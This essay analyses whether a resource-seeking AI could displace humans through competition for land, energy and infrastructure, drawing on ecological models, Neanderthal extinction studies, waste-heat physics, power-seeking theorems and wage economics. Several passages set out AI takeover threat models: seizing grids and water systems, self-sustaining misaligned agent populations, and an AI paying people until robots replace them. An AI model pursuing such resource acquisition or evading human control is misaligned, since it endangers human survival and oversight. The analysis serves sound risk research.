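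**Different needs.** People need food, fresh water, clean air and moderate temperatures, while machines need electricity, metals and cooling. This difference is probably what limits competition most at present, and it would limit it more if AI expanded mostly in deserts or in space. But people and machines both use land, energy and water, and competition over just one necessity can be enough to cause extinction. Cui and colleagues describe a class of models in which each resource is essential, so growth depends on whichever is scarcest. A plant with abundant carbon and nitrogen still dies if the soil has too little phosphorus. Similarly, an AI that took most of the farmland could starve people even if it left them everything else they need. How likely that is depends on how much energy and land there is. Technology also tends to increase the overlap, because an industry with enough electricity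 can use places and materials that were previously worthless to it.

**Refuges.** The Arctic fox has a refuge on the sea ice because the red fox avoids it. It is hard to think of an equivalent for people, who tolerate a much narrower range of conditions than machines. Machines can already operate in deserts, on the seabed and in a vacuum. A warm, well-watered plain suits both people and factories. People might survive in places that were not worth developing, but those places would shrink as development became easier. A reserve that the AI deliberately left alone would depend on its restraint, which is separate from competition.

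**Less competition as the weaker species becomes rare.** When a population shrinks, its surviving members compete less with one another, so each can get more. This is why Chesson defines stable coexistence by recovery from low numbers. But in the equations, a smaller N₁ reduces only the competition within species 1, and even its last member still faces the full effect of the rival, a₁₂K₂. If the rival's capacity is 250, that effect is 125, which exceeds species 1's own capacity of 100, so the population keeps shrinking however few remain.

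Rarity may even make things worse for people. Small populations suffer from inbreeding, difficulty finding mates, and runs of bad luck in births and deaths. A modern population also relies on specialists. A few thousand survivors could not maintain hospitals, fertilizer plants or power grids, so the same land could support fewer people than it does now. Rarity would protect scattered farmers who kept enough good land, but probably not an industrial society in decline.

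Exclusion often takes so long that a change in climate, or conservationists, can interrupt it. In the equations, suppose a rare population can grow by at most 3% a year, its capacity is 100, and the rival's per-head effect is 0.5. If the rival's capacity is 210, just above the threshold, the population halves about every 460 years. At 250 it halves about every 92 years, and at 1,000 about every six. (People with no food would die much faster than this.) Exclusion is therefore slowest when the competitors are nearly matched. *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion* (Badali and Zilman, 2020) likewise starts from the observation that weakly competing species tend to form stable mixtures, while strong competition for one niche brings rapid extinctions. Engineers can redesign a machine in months, and people would have to adapt at a similar speed. A slow start would still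 help, because it would give people time to notice the trend while they could still reverse it.

**Limits on the winner's own growth.** Competitors can coexist only if each limits its own growth more than its rivals' growth, as the red foxes seem to do. Energy, materials, waste heat and the difficulty of coordinating a large system would also limit an AI economy. But technology raises such limits, and the usual argument for resource-seeking AI gives little reason to expect such an AI to stop growing on its own.

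Competition between several AI systems would not necessarily help people. Two systems, each with a capacity of 100 and a per-head effect of 0.5 on the other, would settle at about 67 each. Each would be smaller than it would be alone, but their combined total of about 133 would take more from people than a single system of 100.

In nature, a predator that kills the dominant competitor can save the weaker one. Chesson explains that predation increases what the dominant species must consume to replace its losses. People could similarly raise AI's costs by taxing it, refusing permits or closing power stations, but only while they had the power to enforce these measures.

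All five brakes also apply to competition between humans and AI, but each weakens as the AI's capacity grows. Ecologists can often treat plants' capacities as fixed, but that is the least safe assumption to carry over to AI.

### A competitor whose capacity grew with its culture

Modern humans may be one past case of a competitor that raised its own carrying capacity by invention. Neanderthals lived in Eurasia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within roughly 5,000 years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, adapted the Lotka-Volterra equations to examine whether a difference in culture could explain the Neanderthals' disappearance.

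In their model, each species has a culture level, which one can think of as the number or quality of its tools. A higher culture level raises the species' carrying capacity, and a larger population produces more inventions, which raise the culture level. Because of this feedback, a population living alone can stabilize either at a large size with a high culture level or at a small size with a low one. The two species can end up in different states even if they are equally intelligent.

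Gilpin and colleagues found that a small group of modern humans with a higher culture level could eliminate a larger Neanderthal population. This was more likely if populations grew faster than cultures changed, or if each individual's effect on the competing group depended on the difference in culture. The first condition makes sense because a small, skilled group must grow large enough to sustain its skills before it loses them. AI would hardly have this problem, since a program keeps its skills however few copies are running.

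A sequel, *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018), shows how the result depends on overlap. In its model, the two species have identical learning abilities, growth rates and migration rates, and the same two possible carrying capacities, 20 and 50. Modern humans started with the higher capacity and Neanderthals with the lower, a difference that Wakano and colleagues attribute to historical accident.

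When the per-head effects were 0.1, modern humans at their capacity of 50 used resources that would have supported only 5 Neanderthals (0.1 × 50), and the Neanderthals survived at a density of about 15. When the effects were 0.5, modern humans used enough to support 25 Neanderthals, more than the Neanderthals' capacity of 20, and the Neanderthals died out.

The replacement came in two waves. First, a thin population of modern humans spread into Neanderthal territory and used resources that the Neanderthals did not. Both species then lived there, each at a density of about 13. Later, a second wave arrived with the culture that supported the higher capacity and eliminated the Neanderthals. Coexistence lasted longest in places far from the point of entry. An observer during that period could easily have mistaken it for a lasting balance. By the same reasoning, people could infer little from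 years of peaceful coexistence with AI about what would happen once its capacity rose.

The second wave reversed if a species needed too many skilled individuals to support the higher capacity, and both species ended up at low density everywhere. The model ignores interbreeding, differences in terrain and climate, and any transfer of skills between the species. The last omission matters a good deal for AI, because people could use many of the things that AI systems invented, which would raise their own capacity and might keep them above the threshold. They would need continued access to the inventions and to the resources to use them.

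Researchers are far from agreeing that competition killed the Neanderthals. In *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021) asked 216 researchers, most of them specialists, to rate possible causes from 0 to 6. Demographic causes, such as small population size, averaged 3.41. Environmental causes averaged 3.08 and competition only 2.40, although opinions about the last two varied widely.

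Two rival models explain the Neanderthals' extinction without giving modern humans a competitive advantage. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, showed that the Neanderthals' numbers may have been too small to last even without modern humans. (An Allee effect occurs when a population grows more slowly because it is sparse, for example because mates are hard to find.) *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* assumes that the two species were equally good competitors. In that model, one species must eventually disappear by chance, and migration can determine which.

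Others place more weight on the environment. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* suggests that fragmented Neanderthal groups became trapped in areas that were growing less suitable, though modern humans may have made matters worse. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* links how long the two species coexisted to how many large plant-eating animals a region could support.

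Other studies attribute the Neanderthals' extinction to competition with modern humans. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations and found that Neanderthals and modern humans exploited similar niches. *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, in Popular Archaeology, describes simulations in which only competition reproduced such a rapid disappearance. These explanations can overlap with inbreeding and bad luck, which could have wiped out groups that competition had already made small.

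It is also unclear how peaceful any competition was. Marcus Feldman, one of the model's creators, told Stanford News, "Presumably there was a lot of violence going on at that time" (*Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers*, 2016). But *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* says that researchers have not substantiated direct confrontations. If Feldman is right, the use of shared resources alone may not explain the Neanderthals' extinction. The model is therefore best taken as proof that a competitor with a growing capacity could eliminate an equally intelligent species without violence, but it is only weak evidence that this has happened.

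Geneticists have more direct evidence about a later encounter between Europe's hunter-gatherers and the farmers who began to arrive about 8,500 years ago. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* estimates a per-head competitive effect of about 0.2, which would mean the two groups shared about a fifth of their resources. It puts the farmers' effective population, a genetic measure of breeding numbers, at three to seven times that of the hunter-gatherers.

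If those ratios roughly reflect carrying capacities, the farmers at full strength would have used between 0.6 and 1.4 times the hunter-gatherers' capacity, a range around the threshold of 1. That fits the long period when both ways of life existed in central Europe. The hunter-gatherers also had children with the farmers, as Neanderthals did with modern humans, so some of their descendants lived on in the population that replaced them. People could not survive among machines in this way, because they could not have children with them.

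## Whether AI could take the energy, land and infrastructure people need

A weed needs roughly the same soil, rain and temperatures as the plants it displaces, so it can seldom make a place unfit for them without making it unfit for itself. But machines need no food or mild weather, so they could keep working on an Earth that had become too hot or too built over to feed anyone. This is the main physical difference between a resource-seeking AI and an introduced competitor such as a weed. How much it matters depends on how little people can live on and how far machines could multiply.

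### What people need

An adult eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day, an average power of about 100 watts. Eight billion people live on about 0.8 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). Earth absorbs roughly 121,000 terawatts of sunlight, so energy itself is not scarce. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) estimate in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. That averages about 116 watts, slightly more than one person needs.

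However, people depend on farming, which converts very little sunlight into food. Farms and pastures cover nearly 50 million square kilometres, about a third of all land, or almost 6,000 square metres per person. A solar panel that turns a fifth of the light into electricity gets around a hundred times as much energy from a field as a typical grain crop does. People could manage with somewhat less farmland, because about two-thirds of it is pasture and they could live mostly on plants. An AI would have to take a large part of the cropland before food ran short everywhere, although the poorest people would go hungry long before that.

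A person drinks only a few litres of water a day but dies within days without it. Farming uses far more, about 70% of the fresh water people draw from rivers, lakes and wells. Data centres often cool their equipment with fresh water because it is cheap, but unlike people and crops, which need fresh water, they can use treated sewage, seawater or air instead.

People also have to get rid of heat. Nearly all of the 100 watts that a body takes in as food leaves it as heat, in hot weather mainly through the evaporation of sweat, which humid air slows. Physiologists measure the combined effect of heat and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 35 °C, even a healthy person resting in the shade is likely to die within hours. Computer chips can tolerate much more heat than people can, and routinely run at 70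 °C or more.

### Control of power, water and supplies

More than half of the world's people live in towns and cities, which produce little of their own food or water. Electric pumps bring in water and carry away sewage, and treatment plants need power and chemicals to make the water safe. Lorries that refuel at electric pumps restock shops every few days, and most large shops and their suppliers can hardly trade when payment systems fail. Farms depend on the same networks. By common estimates, nearly half of humanity eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, which factories make mostly from natural gas.

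An AI that controlled a few of these systems could therefore cause mass death while occupying hardly any land. The food and water would still exist, but people could not reach them. The AI might not have to seize control, because utilities already use AI to monitor grids and transformers, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Utilities also have good reasons to let it do more.

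How many people would die depends on how long the failure lasted and whether anyone outside could help. Hurricane Maria cut off power to nearly all of Puerto Rico in 2017, and full restoration took most of a year. The official estimate is about 3,000 excess deaths among some 3.3 million people, or roughly one in a thousand. But repair crews, fuel and money came from the mainland. Past blackouts suggest only a minimum death rate for whole continents losing power at once, because nobody could send help on that scale. An opponent that undid the repairs would make the death rate far higher.

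Machines depend on the grid too, which gives an AI a reason to keep it running, but that reason may be weakening. Connecting to the grid takes so long in the United States that developers are building gas-fired power stations at their data centres. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of capacity from these stations may supply data centres by 2030. Most operators still prefer the grid, but a data centre with its own supply could keep running when the surrounding city lost power.

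### What data centres use today

AI currently uses a small share of the world's electricity. The IEA reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts and 17% more than the year before. The whole world used 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres accounted for 1.7%. AI is responsible for only part of that, because data centres also handle email, films and bank records. But electricity use by AI-focused centres grew by 50% in the year.

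The IEA projects that all data centres together will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Its November forecast, reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), was much the same. Kitson (2026) reports the agency's emissions forecast in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

The figures for water and land are rougher. Data centres use between a few hundred billion and a few trillion litres of fresh water a year, depending on whether the count includes water used by the power stations that supply them. People withdraw about 4,000 trillion litres a year in all, so the data centres' share is below a thousandth, though it can still matter a great deal to a dry town with a large data centre. If each gigawatt needs five square kilometres of buildings and grounds, a generous allowance, all the world's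 data centres would fit into 300 square kilometres. Solar panels to power them would cover about 2,400 square kilometres more, slightly less than the area of Luxembourg.

AI already competes with other users for hardware. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use, to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. Shortages like these make phones and power stations more expensive, but they don't directly deprive anyone of food.

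People and companies, not AI agents, direct all of this demand. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026. The companies are spending because they expect customers to pay, and the IEA warns that the pace depends on investors staying confident. Local residents increasingly oppose new sites. Current consumption is therefore not evidence of what an AI would want for itself, but it does show how much equipment an AI could use if it took over.

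In recent years, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold annually, yet total consumption has kept rising because people found more for AI to do and chose more demanding tasks. This pattern may carry over to an AI with an open-ended goal. It too would have a reason to use whatever energy it saved, so greater efficiency would not necessarily leave more for people.

### How far growth could go

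Small quantities become large if they keep doubling, and energy use has an unavoidable side effect. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, whatever they do with it. Heat from nuclear reactions or burning fuel adds to what the Sun supplies, and the planet warms until it radiates the extra away. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out what this does to an Earth-like planet whose inhabitants use ever more energy. Their formula for the warming can be written as

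ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^¼ − 1]

- ΔT is the rise in average surface temperature.
- T₀ is the temperature before the extra heat, 288 kelvins or 15 °C.
- Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface.
- F is the sunlight absorbed per square metre, on average.

A surface that faces the Sun directly receives 1,360 watts per square metre. A sphere has four times the area of the disc it presents to the Sun, and the Earth reflects about 30% of the light, so F is 1,360/4 × 0.7, or 238 watts per square metre. Over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, this comes to the 121,000 terawatts mentioned earlier.

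One per cent of that is about 1,200 terawatts, some 22,000 times what data centres use now. Their consumption would have to double between 14 and 15 times to reach that level. At 17% growth a year, it doubles every 4.4 years. The table applies the same arithmetic to the larger amounts of heat needed to reach the warming thresholds Balbi and Lingam discuss.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Doublings from today | Years at 17% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
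|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 °C | 14.4 | 64 | 14 |
| 8.6% | 6 °C | 17.5 | 77 | 18 |
| 18% | 12 °C | 18.6 | 82 | 19 |
| 72% | 42 °C | 20.6 | 91 | 21 |

At 1%, the waste heat would be 2.4 watts per square metre, almost as much as the 2.7 watts that Balbi and Lingam give for the present human greenhouse effect. That would be serious but survivable. They assume that a rapid rise of 6 °C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. At 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. At 42 °C, the planet could start losing its water to space. About four doublings separate the first row from the third, so if waste heat doubled every year, people would have roughly four years between survivable warming and warming that many could not survive.

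Balbi and Lingam point out that these temperatures are probably too low, because the formula leaves out atmospheric changes that would add to the warming. The table also includes only the electricity itself. A nuclear or coal-fired power station releases about two units of waste heat for each unit of electricity, so machines running on such power would reach every threshold about one and a half doublings sooner.

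An AI economy could keep growing after the heat it produced had become dangerous to people. A rise of 12 °C would make data centres more expensive to cool, but it would be catastrophic for farming. Even if the AI left every city and field untouched, the heat would reach people through the air and sea. Some might survive near the poles or in cooled shelters if they had power and food. The others would die as a by-product of the AI economy.

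Exponential growth seldom lasts for twenty doublings, and human energy use has grown by only about 2% a year since 1800. At that rate, it would take another two centuries for waste heat to equal 1% of absorbed sunlight. Growth fast enough to be dangerous within decades depends on machines replacing human labour.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how quickly such an economy could copy itself if it could also manufacture its workers. He found that it would take about a year, or well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things. Without fossil fuels, it would take closer to two years. Today's economy grows much more slowly because there are no workers to staff extra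 factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce instead of reinvesting it.

Growth would start more slowly. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If it then doubled every year, the world's electricity supply, now about sixty times what data centres use, would reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs twelve or thirteen years after the boom began. If it doubled every two years instead, this would take about nineteen years.

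Binder assumes an AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, and writes that current systems are not close to that. He also assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, which he thinks makes his estimate too low. He expects a serious shortage only of oil, and argues that because mining is only about 1% of output, even large increases in its cost would do little harm. This argument is reasonable for an economy ten times larger than today's, but the scenarios above require one several hundred times larger, and nobody knows whether the ratios in the tables would hold at that size. Governments might also restrict the build-out, though Binder doubts that they could stop it, since any country that allowed it would soon be far richer than its neighbours.

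Solar panels add less heat than power stations that burn fuel or split atoms, because the ground beneath the panels would have absorbed much of the same light anyway. They warm the planet only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam put the added heat from perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels at 30% of the power they generate. Real panels add more heat per unit of electricity, but still less than those power stations.

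But generating 1,200 terawatts with solar panels would require about 52 million square kilometres, or a third of all land, assuming 116 watts of sunlight per square metre and panels that convert a fifth of it. That is slightly more than the area of all the world's farms and pastures. An AI economy on solar power would thus compete with human food production for land while its waste heat was still tolerable. It might use deserts and the surface of the sea first, and it could avoid both the land and heat problems by putting its panels and computers in space. Whether it would then leave the Earth alone depends on its goals.

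### Whether an indifferent AI would leave people alone

An AI with no interest in people would not necessarily ignore them, even if it could find more energy elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a formal model to show why.

One mathematical model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state at any moment. An agent has a stock of resources, which may include energy, materials or technology. At each step, it divides the stock among the regions and chooses an action in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to the final state of every region and picks the feasible plan with the highest total value.

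An agent is indifferent to a region if it values every possible state of that region equally. If humans live in such a region, the agent has no reason to change anything there for its own sake, but it may still want the resources the region contains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources and replaces the ones it used. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

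In their central theorem, u is the highest value the agent can achieve across all the other regions without taking anything from the human one. Suppose a cheap lunch in the human region would supply the resources for a plan worth more than u elsewhere. The agent values all states of the human region equally, so it loses nothing by changing that region and gains value elsewhere. Every optimal plan therefore takes resources from the human region.

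A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the human region. The result still holds if the most the agent could lose by changing that region is smaller than what it gains elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can achieve 100 without the region's resources and 103 with them. It will take them if it is indifferent to the region, or if the most it could lose there is 2. If it could lose 5, the theorem no longer determines what it will do.

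Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn any digit, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the digit into an X. It can also use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose the human region is 0110 and the only other region is 0000. If the agent cares nothing about the human region, it burns all four digits there, leaving XXXX, and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111.

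An agent that cares about the human region does not necessarily preserve it. If the agent also values 1s there, it will turn some of the region's digits into 1s and burn others, leaving at most one 0. If the humans had reasons for wanting 0110, they lose whether or not the agent cares about the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say themselves that their mathematics is simple, and the results depend mostly on the assumptions. The theorems prove only that the agent will take something from the human region, a condition that a single solar farm in the Sahara would meet. The agent strips the region bare only in the toy universe, where every digit yields the same energy and the agent has enough uses elsewhere for all of it. On Earth, the last farmland might be worth less to an AI than the effort of clearing it.

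The agent also has to want as much as possible. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, counts this result among the theorems meant to formalize the idea that AI agents are likely to seek power. He distinguishes finding something useful from pursuing it, but the agent in the model always pursues what it finds useful, because by definition it carries out the best plan available. An agent that stopped when its results were good enough would not have to take anything. An agent with scruples about theft or killing does not fit the model well either, since only the final state of each region counts, not how the agent brought it about.

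A third assumption is that there is only one agent. The model treats people and other AI systems as part of the agent's surroundings, and the agent can predict how they will respond. If human resistance makes taking resources use up more than it yields, the theorem does not apply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this, and expect the agent to trade with people for as long as trade gains it more than force. They expect that to change if the agent becomes much more powerful than humanity. They also admit that a real AI could not search through every possible plan, so the model describes what such a system would do if it could find out how.

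Within these limits, the model counters the objection that there is plenty of energy in space. An AI that could gather a million times more elsewhere would still gain by adding the Earth's resources, unless taking them used more than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that exception unlikely, because a square metre receives 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre of land stores about 100 million. Burning everything alive on a patch of ground would therefore yield only as much energy as ten days of sunlight there. This suggests that an AI planning more than two weeks ahead would value the land more than the bodies on it, and that people would be in the way of its using the land.

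The model cannot show whether real AI systems would be indifferent. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gives his personal view in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If AI systems held all the power and had no motive to keep people alive, he expects that everyone would die, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks they would probably have at least a slight motive, which could be enough because sparing people would take so few resources. Allowing for that, he guesses that if AI took over, there would be about a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a high share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. Averaged over all the cases, he expects expansion to kill around 30% of people. Such outcomes are physically possible, but these rough estimates depend mostly on what the AI would want.

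### Growth without human support

All of this assumes that machines can go on multiplying after people have stopped helping them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask what would allow a population of misaligned AI agents to grow by itself. They count a member as one active AI system that can help to add more, so a copied file or an idle computer does not count. Over any period, the population makes attempts to add members and also loses some, because people shut them down or they run out of resources. It grows if

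p × κ > μ.

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ (kappa) is the average number of new members per existing member after a success, and μ (mu) is the fraction of members lost in the same period. If a success adds one new member for every two existing ones and the population loses a tenth of its members each period, attempts must succeed more than 20% of the time for the population to grow.

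When agents work separately, the size of their population doesn't affect whether it grows or declines. When they cooperate, they can share work and discoveries, so p rises with the size of the group, and the group must exceed a threshold size to keep growing. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's illustrations, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time and dies out, whereas a group of more than about 463 equally capable agents would keep growing. This is a strong Allee effect, and it would help the newcomer once its population passed the threshold.

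A laboratory therefore cannot show that ten thousand agents are safe by testing sixteen. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing group size gradually under controlled conditions and measuring how the groups' abilities grow. They describe their model as a toy and do not claim that any existing population is near its threshold. The model assumes that a group never runs short of anything to expand into, and that it loses the same fraction of its members at any size, though a larger group would be easier to notice.

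The last assumption matters most for whether AI could take land and energy. Agents that only spread among existing computers can't outgrow the supply of computers, which people make and power. To grow beyond that, an AI population would need new chips and power stations, and factories to produce them. It would also have to be able to replace or persuade every human worker in the supply chain. Even staying the same size would take a good deal of industry. If a fifth of its machines wore out each year, it would have to build that many new ones before it could grow.

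There are currently far too few robots for this. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gearbox, would currently limit them to roughly 500,000 a year. But production has been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would reach the limit in two and a half years. Binder argues that automation does not have to be complete, because if one task in twenty still needed people, the economy could grow twentyfold before running short of workers.

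An AI could also pay people to help it. Companies already build data centres as fast as they can because it is profitable, and they might do the same for a customer that was not human. An AI could then expand without first automating all the work, but its dependence on people would also protect them for a time. As long as it needed miners, electricians and chip engineers, killing people on a large scale would cut off its own supplies, and it would have reason to keep their farms and power grids working. A patient AI could accept that arrangement until its robots could do the work.

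## How people could lose their livelihood to AI without violence

An AI that buys what it wants instead of seizing it can still leave people without food and shelter if they have too little to offer in return. This can happen without anyone breaking a law or wishing them harm.

### Why having a job may not be enough

The usual argument that people will keep their jobs relies on comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than someone else would. Even a person who is worse than a machine at every task has a comparative advantage in something.

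In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) explains how people could keep paid work even when AI is better at it. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by acting as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. The AI is five times as productive at medicine, but using it there would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000. Its owner therefore uses it for engineering, and the human sees the patient. The argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. In this example the limit is computing power, which people can live without.

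Comparative advantage means that people will have something useful to do, but it does not determine what the work pays, how many jobs there will be, or who will get the gains, as *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a person earns $20,000 a year and eats the food grown on a fifth of a hectare, roughly the world's cropland per person. The plot's owner could earn $2,000 a year by covering it with solar panels, so a farmer must pay about that much to rent it. The farmer passes the cost on in the price of food, which the person can easily afford. Then AI companies find more valuable uses for electricity and offer $50,000 a year for the plot. Meanwhile, AI has made the whole economy richer and the person's wage has doubled to $40,000. But the harvest must now bring in more than $50,000, or the owner will rent the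 plot to an AI company, so the person can no longer afford to eat despite still having a job.

Someone who owned the plot could keep eating its harvest, or rent it out and become rich. The owner would be in trouble only if the government taxed the land on its new market value and the owner couldn't pay the tax.

Markets have contributed to starvation before. Smith mentions a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, which growing cash crops probably made worse. Distant buyers could pay more for the land's crops than the people living on it could.

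### What economists expect to happen to wages

When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he wrote that AI taking all the jobs was less of an economic danger than AI using up the land and energy people need. He therefore favours legal limits on data centres' use of both. Such limits would reserve resources for people and also hold down the amount of AI, which comparative advantage requires.

Smith thinks governments may not have to act, because chip factories are expensive and their cost doubles about every four years. If a shortage of factories limits AI, AI will not need to bid for everyone's energy. That protection would weaken if machines could build the factories, as they do in the industrial boom Binder describes.

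Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

- Y is total output, and A is the level of technology.
- L is labour, including any AI that can replace people.
- K is capital, such as factories and roads, and W is land.
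- The exponents a, b and c measure how strongly output depends on labour, capital and land. They add up to 1.

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output that one more worker adds, which in this formula is aY/L. If AI multiplies labour and capital by n while land stays fixed, the wage is divided by nᶜ. If c is 0.1, multiplying labour and capital by 1,000 halves the wage.

Doubling productivity through better technology would be enough to make up for that, and Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years. But technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more machines pushes wages down. Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within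 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

The formula gives a harsher result if we measure wages in land instead of goods. A hectare earns cY/W in rent, so a year's wage can rent (a/c) × (W/L) hectares. The level of technology cancels out, so if machines multiply the labour force by a thousand, a wage rents a thousandth of the land it used to, however productive the economy has become. American cropland now rents for roughly $400 a hectare, so a salary of $60,000 could rent 150 hectares, about 750 times the plot in the example. A thousandfold growth in labour would use up that margin unless farmers also raised their yields. The formula crudely assumes that land always receives the same share of income, but it shows why a rising wage is a poor guide to whether people can feed themselves.

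Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell too low to live on, workers died, labour became scarce and wages eventually rose again. AI removes this correction because machines can replace the workers who died. Wages can then fall as low as the cost of running a machine, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Similarly, in the Lotka-Volterra equations for competing species, a species that becomes rare faces no less competition from its rival if the rival remains abundant.

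In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages by assuming that only human skill and computing power are scarce. In the long run, a worker can earn no more than the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Labour's share of total income therefore falls towards zero as computing power grows. By Restrepo's figures, a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, so all the brains on Earth perform at most about 10²⁸, while computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

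Even so, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines sending a small cross-section of the workforce to a zone without AI, where they would work as people did before and produce output worth their old wages. If they earned less than that in the economy with AI, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they cannot be earning less.

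Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects AI to expand the supply of both. He also argues that wages and rents combined would still rise, and that people would receive the rents because they own the land. That is reassuring about humanity's total income, but higher rents do not help people who own no land. He and Barnett therefore disagree mostly about how soon land and energy will become scarce, which depends on how far AI industry expands.

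### Income without wages

People who own enough capital, or receive enough from the government, do not need a wage. Barnett says this is why he is not predicting starvation. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) develops the point on the blog of Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible.

Barnett and colleagues compare future humans with the citizens of Qatar. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, while citizens can retire at 50 on pensions worth at least $5,700 a month. If automation made the American economy ten times larger and tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Rich countries already spend between 15% and 35% of their income on social programmes, although many wealthy people would prefer to pay less tax. Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost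 nothing might starve, but consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies, who are a minority of the world's population.

Such a transfer could be a small share of the economy. In Barnett's formula, land always earns the fraction c of all income, so a transfer worth the same fraction would be enough to rent every hectare. People would need far less than that to secure their food. But the payment would have to grow with the economy, because one that only kept up with the average price of goods would buy less and less food as rents rose.

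Property and transfers could therefore protect people almost completely, as long as somebody enforced them. Migrant workers in Qatar cannot vote or change the pension law, and the comparison assumes that AI would likewise never gain power over people. Smith worries, among other things, that AI could gain ownership of itself. An AI that controlled the courts or the police could stop the payments.

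### What happened to horses

American horses show what can happen to workers who own nothing. Southeast AgNet (2026), a farm news service, reports that the number of tractors on American farms rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954. Over the same period, the number of horses and mules on farms fell by more than 80%, from more than 25 million to about 4.1 million, halving about every 13 years. The decline was slower at first. The population fell by 44% in the first twenty years, then by 46% of what remained in the next ten.

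Feeding horses took a great deal of land. According to *Reshaping the Landscape*, farm draft animals ate the output of about 22% of harvested American cropland between 1880 and 1920, and those in cities and mines ate the output of another 5%. The area that fed them peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915. A farmer who replaced a team with a tractor could grow food for sale on the land that had fed the team.

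The horses were doomed because city land for stables and their keepers' time became too valuable to spend on them, not because feed ran short. Smith points out that calories became cheaper during this period. Similarly, cheap food would not save people who had no money and whom nobody wanted to support.

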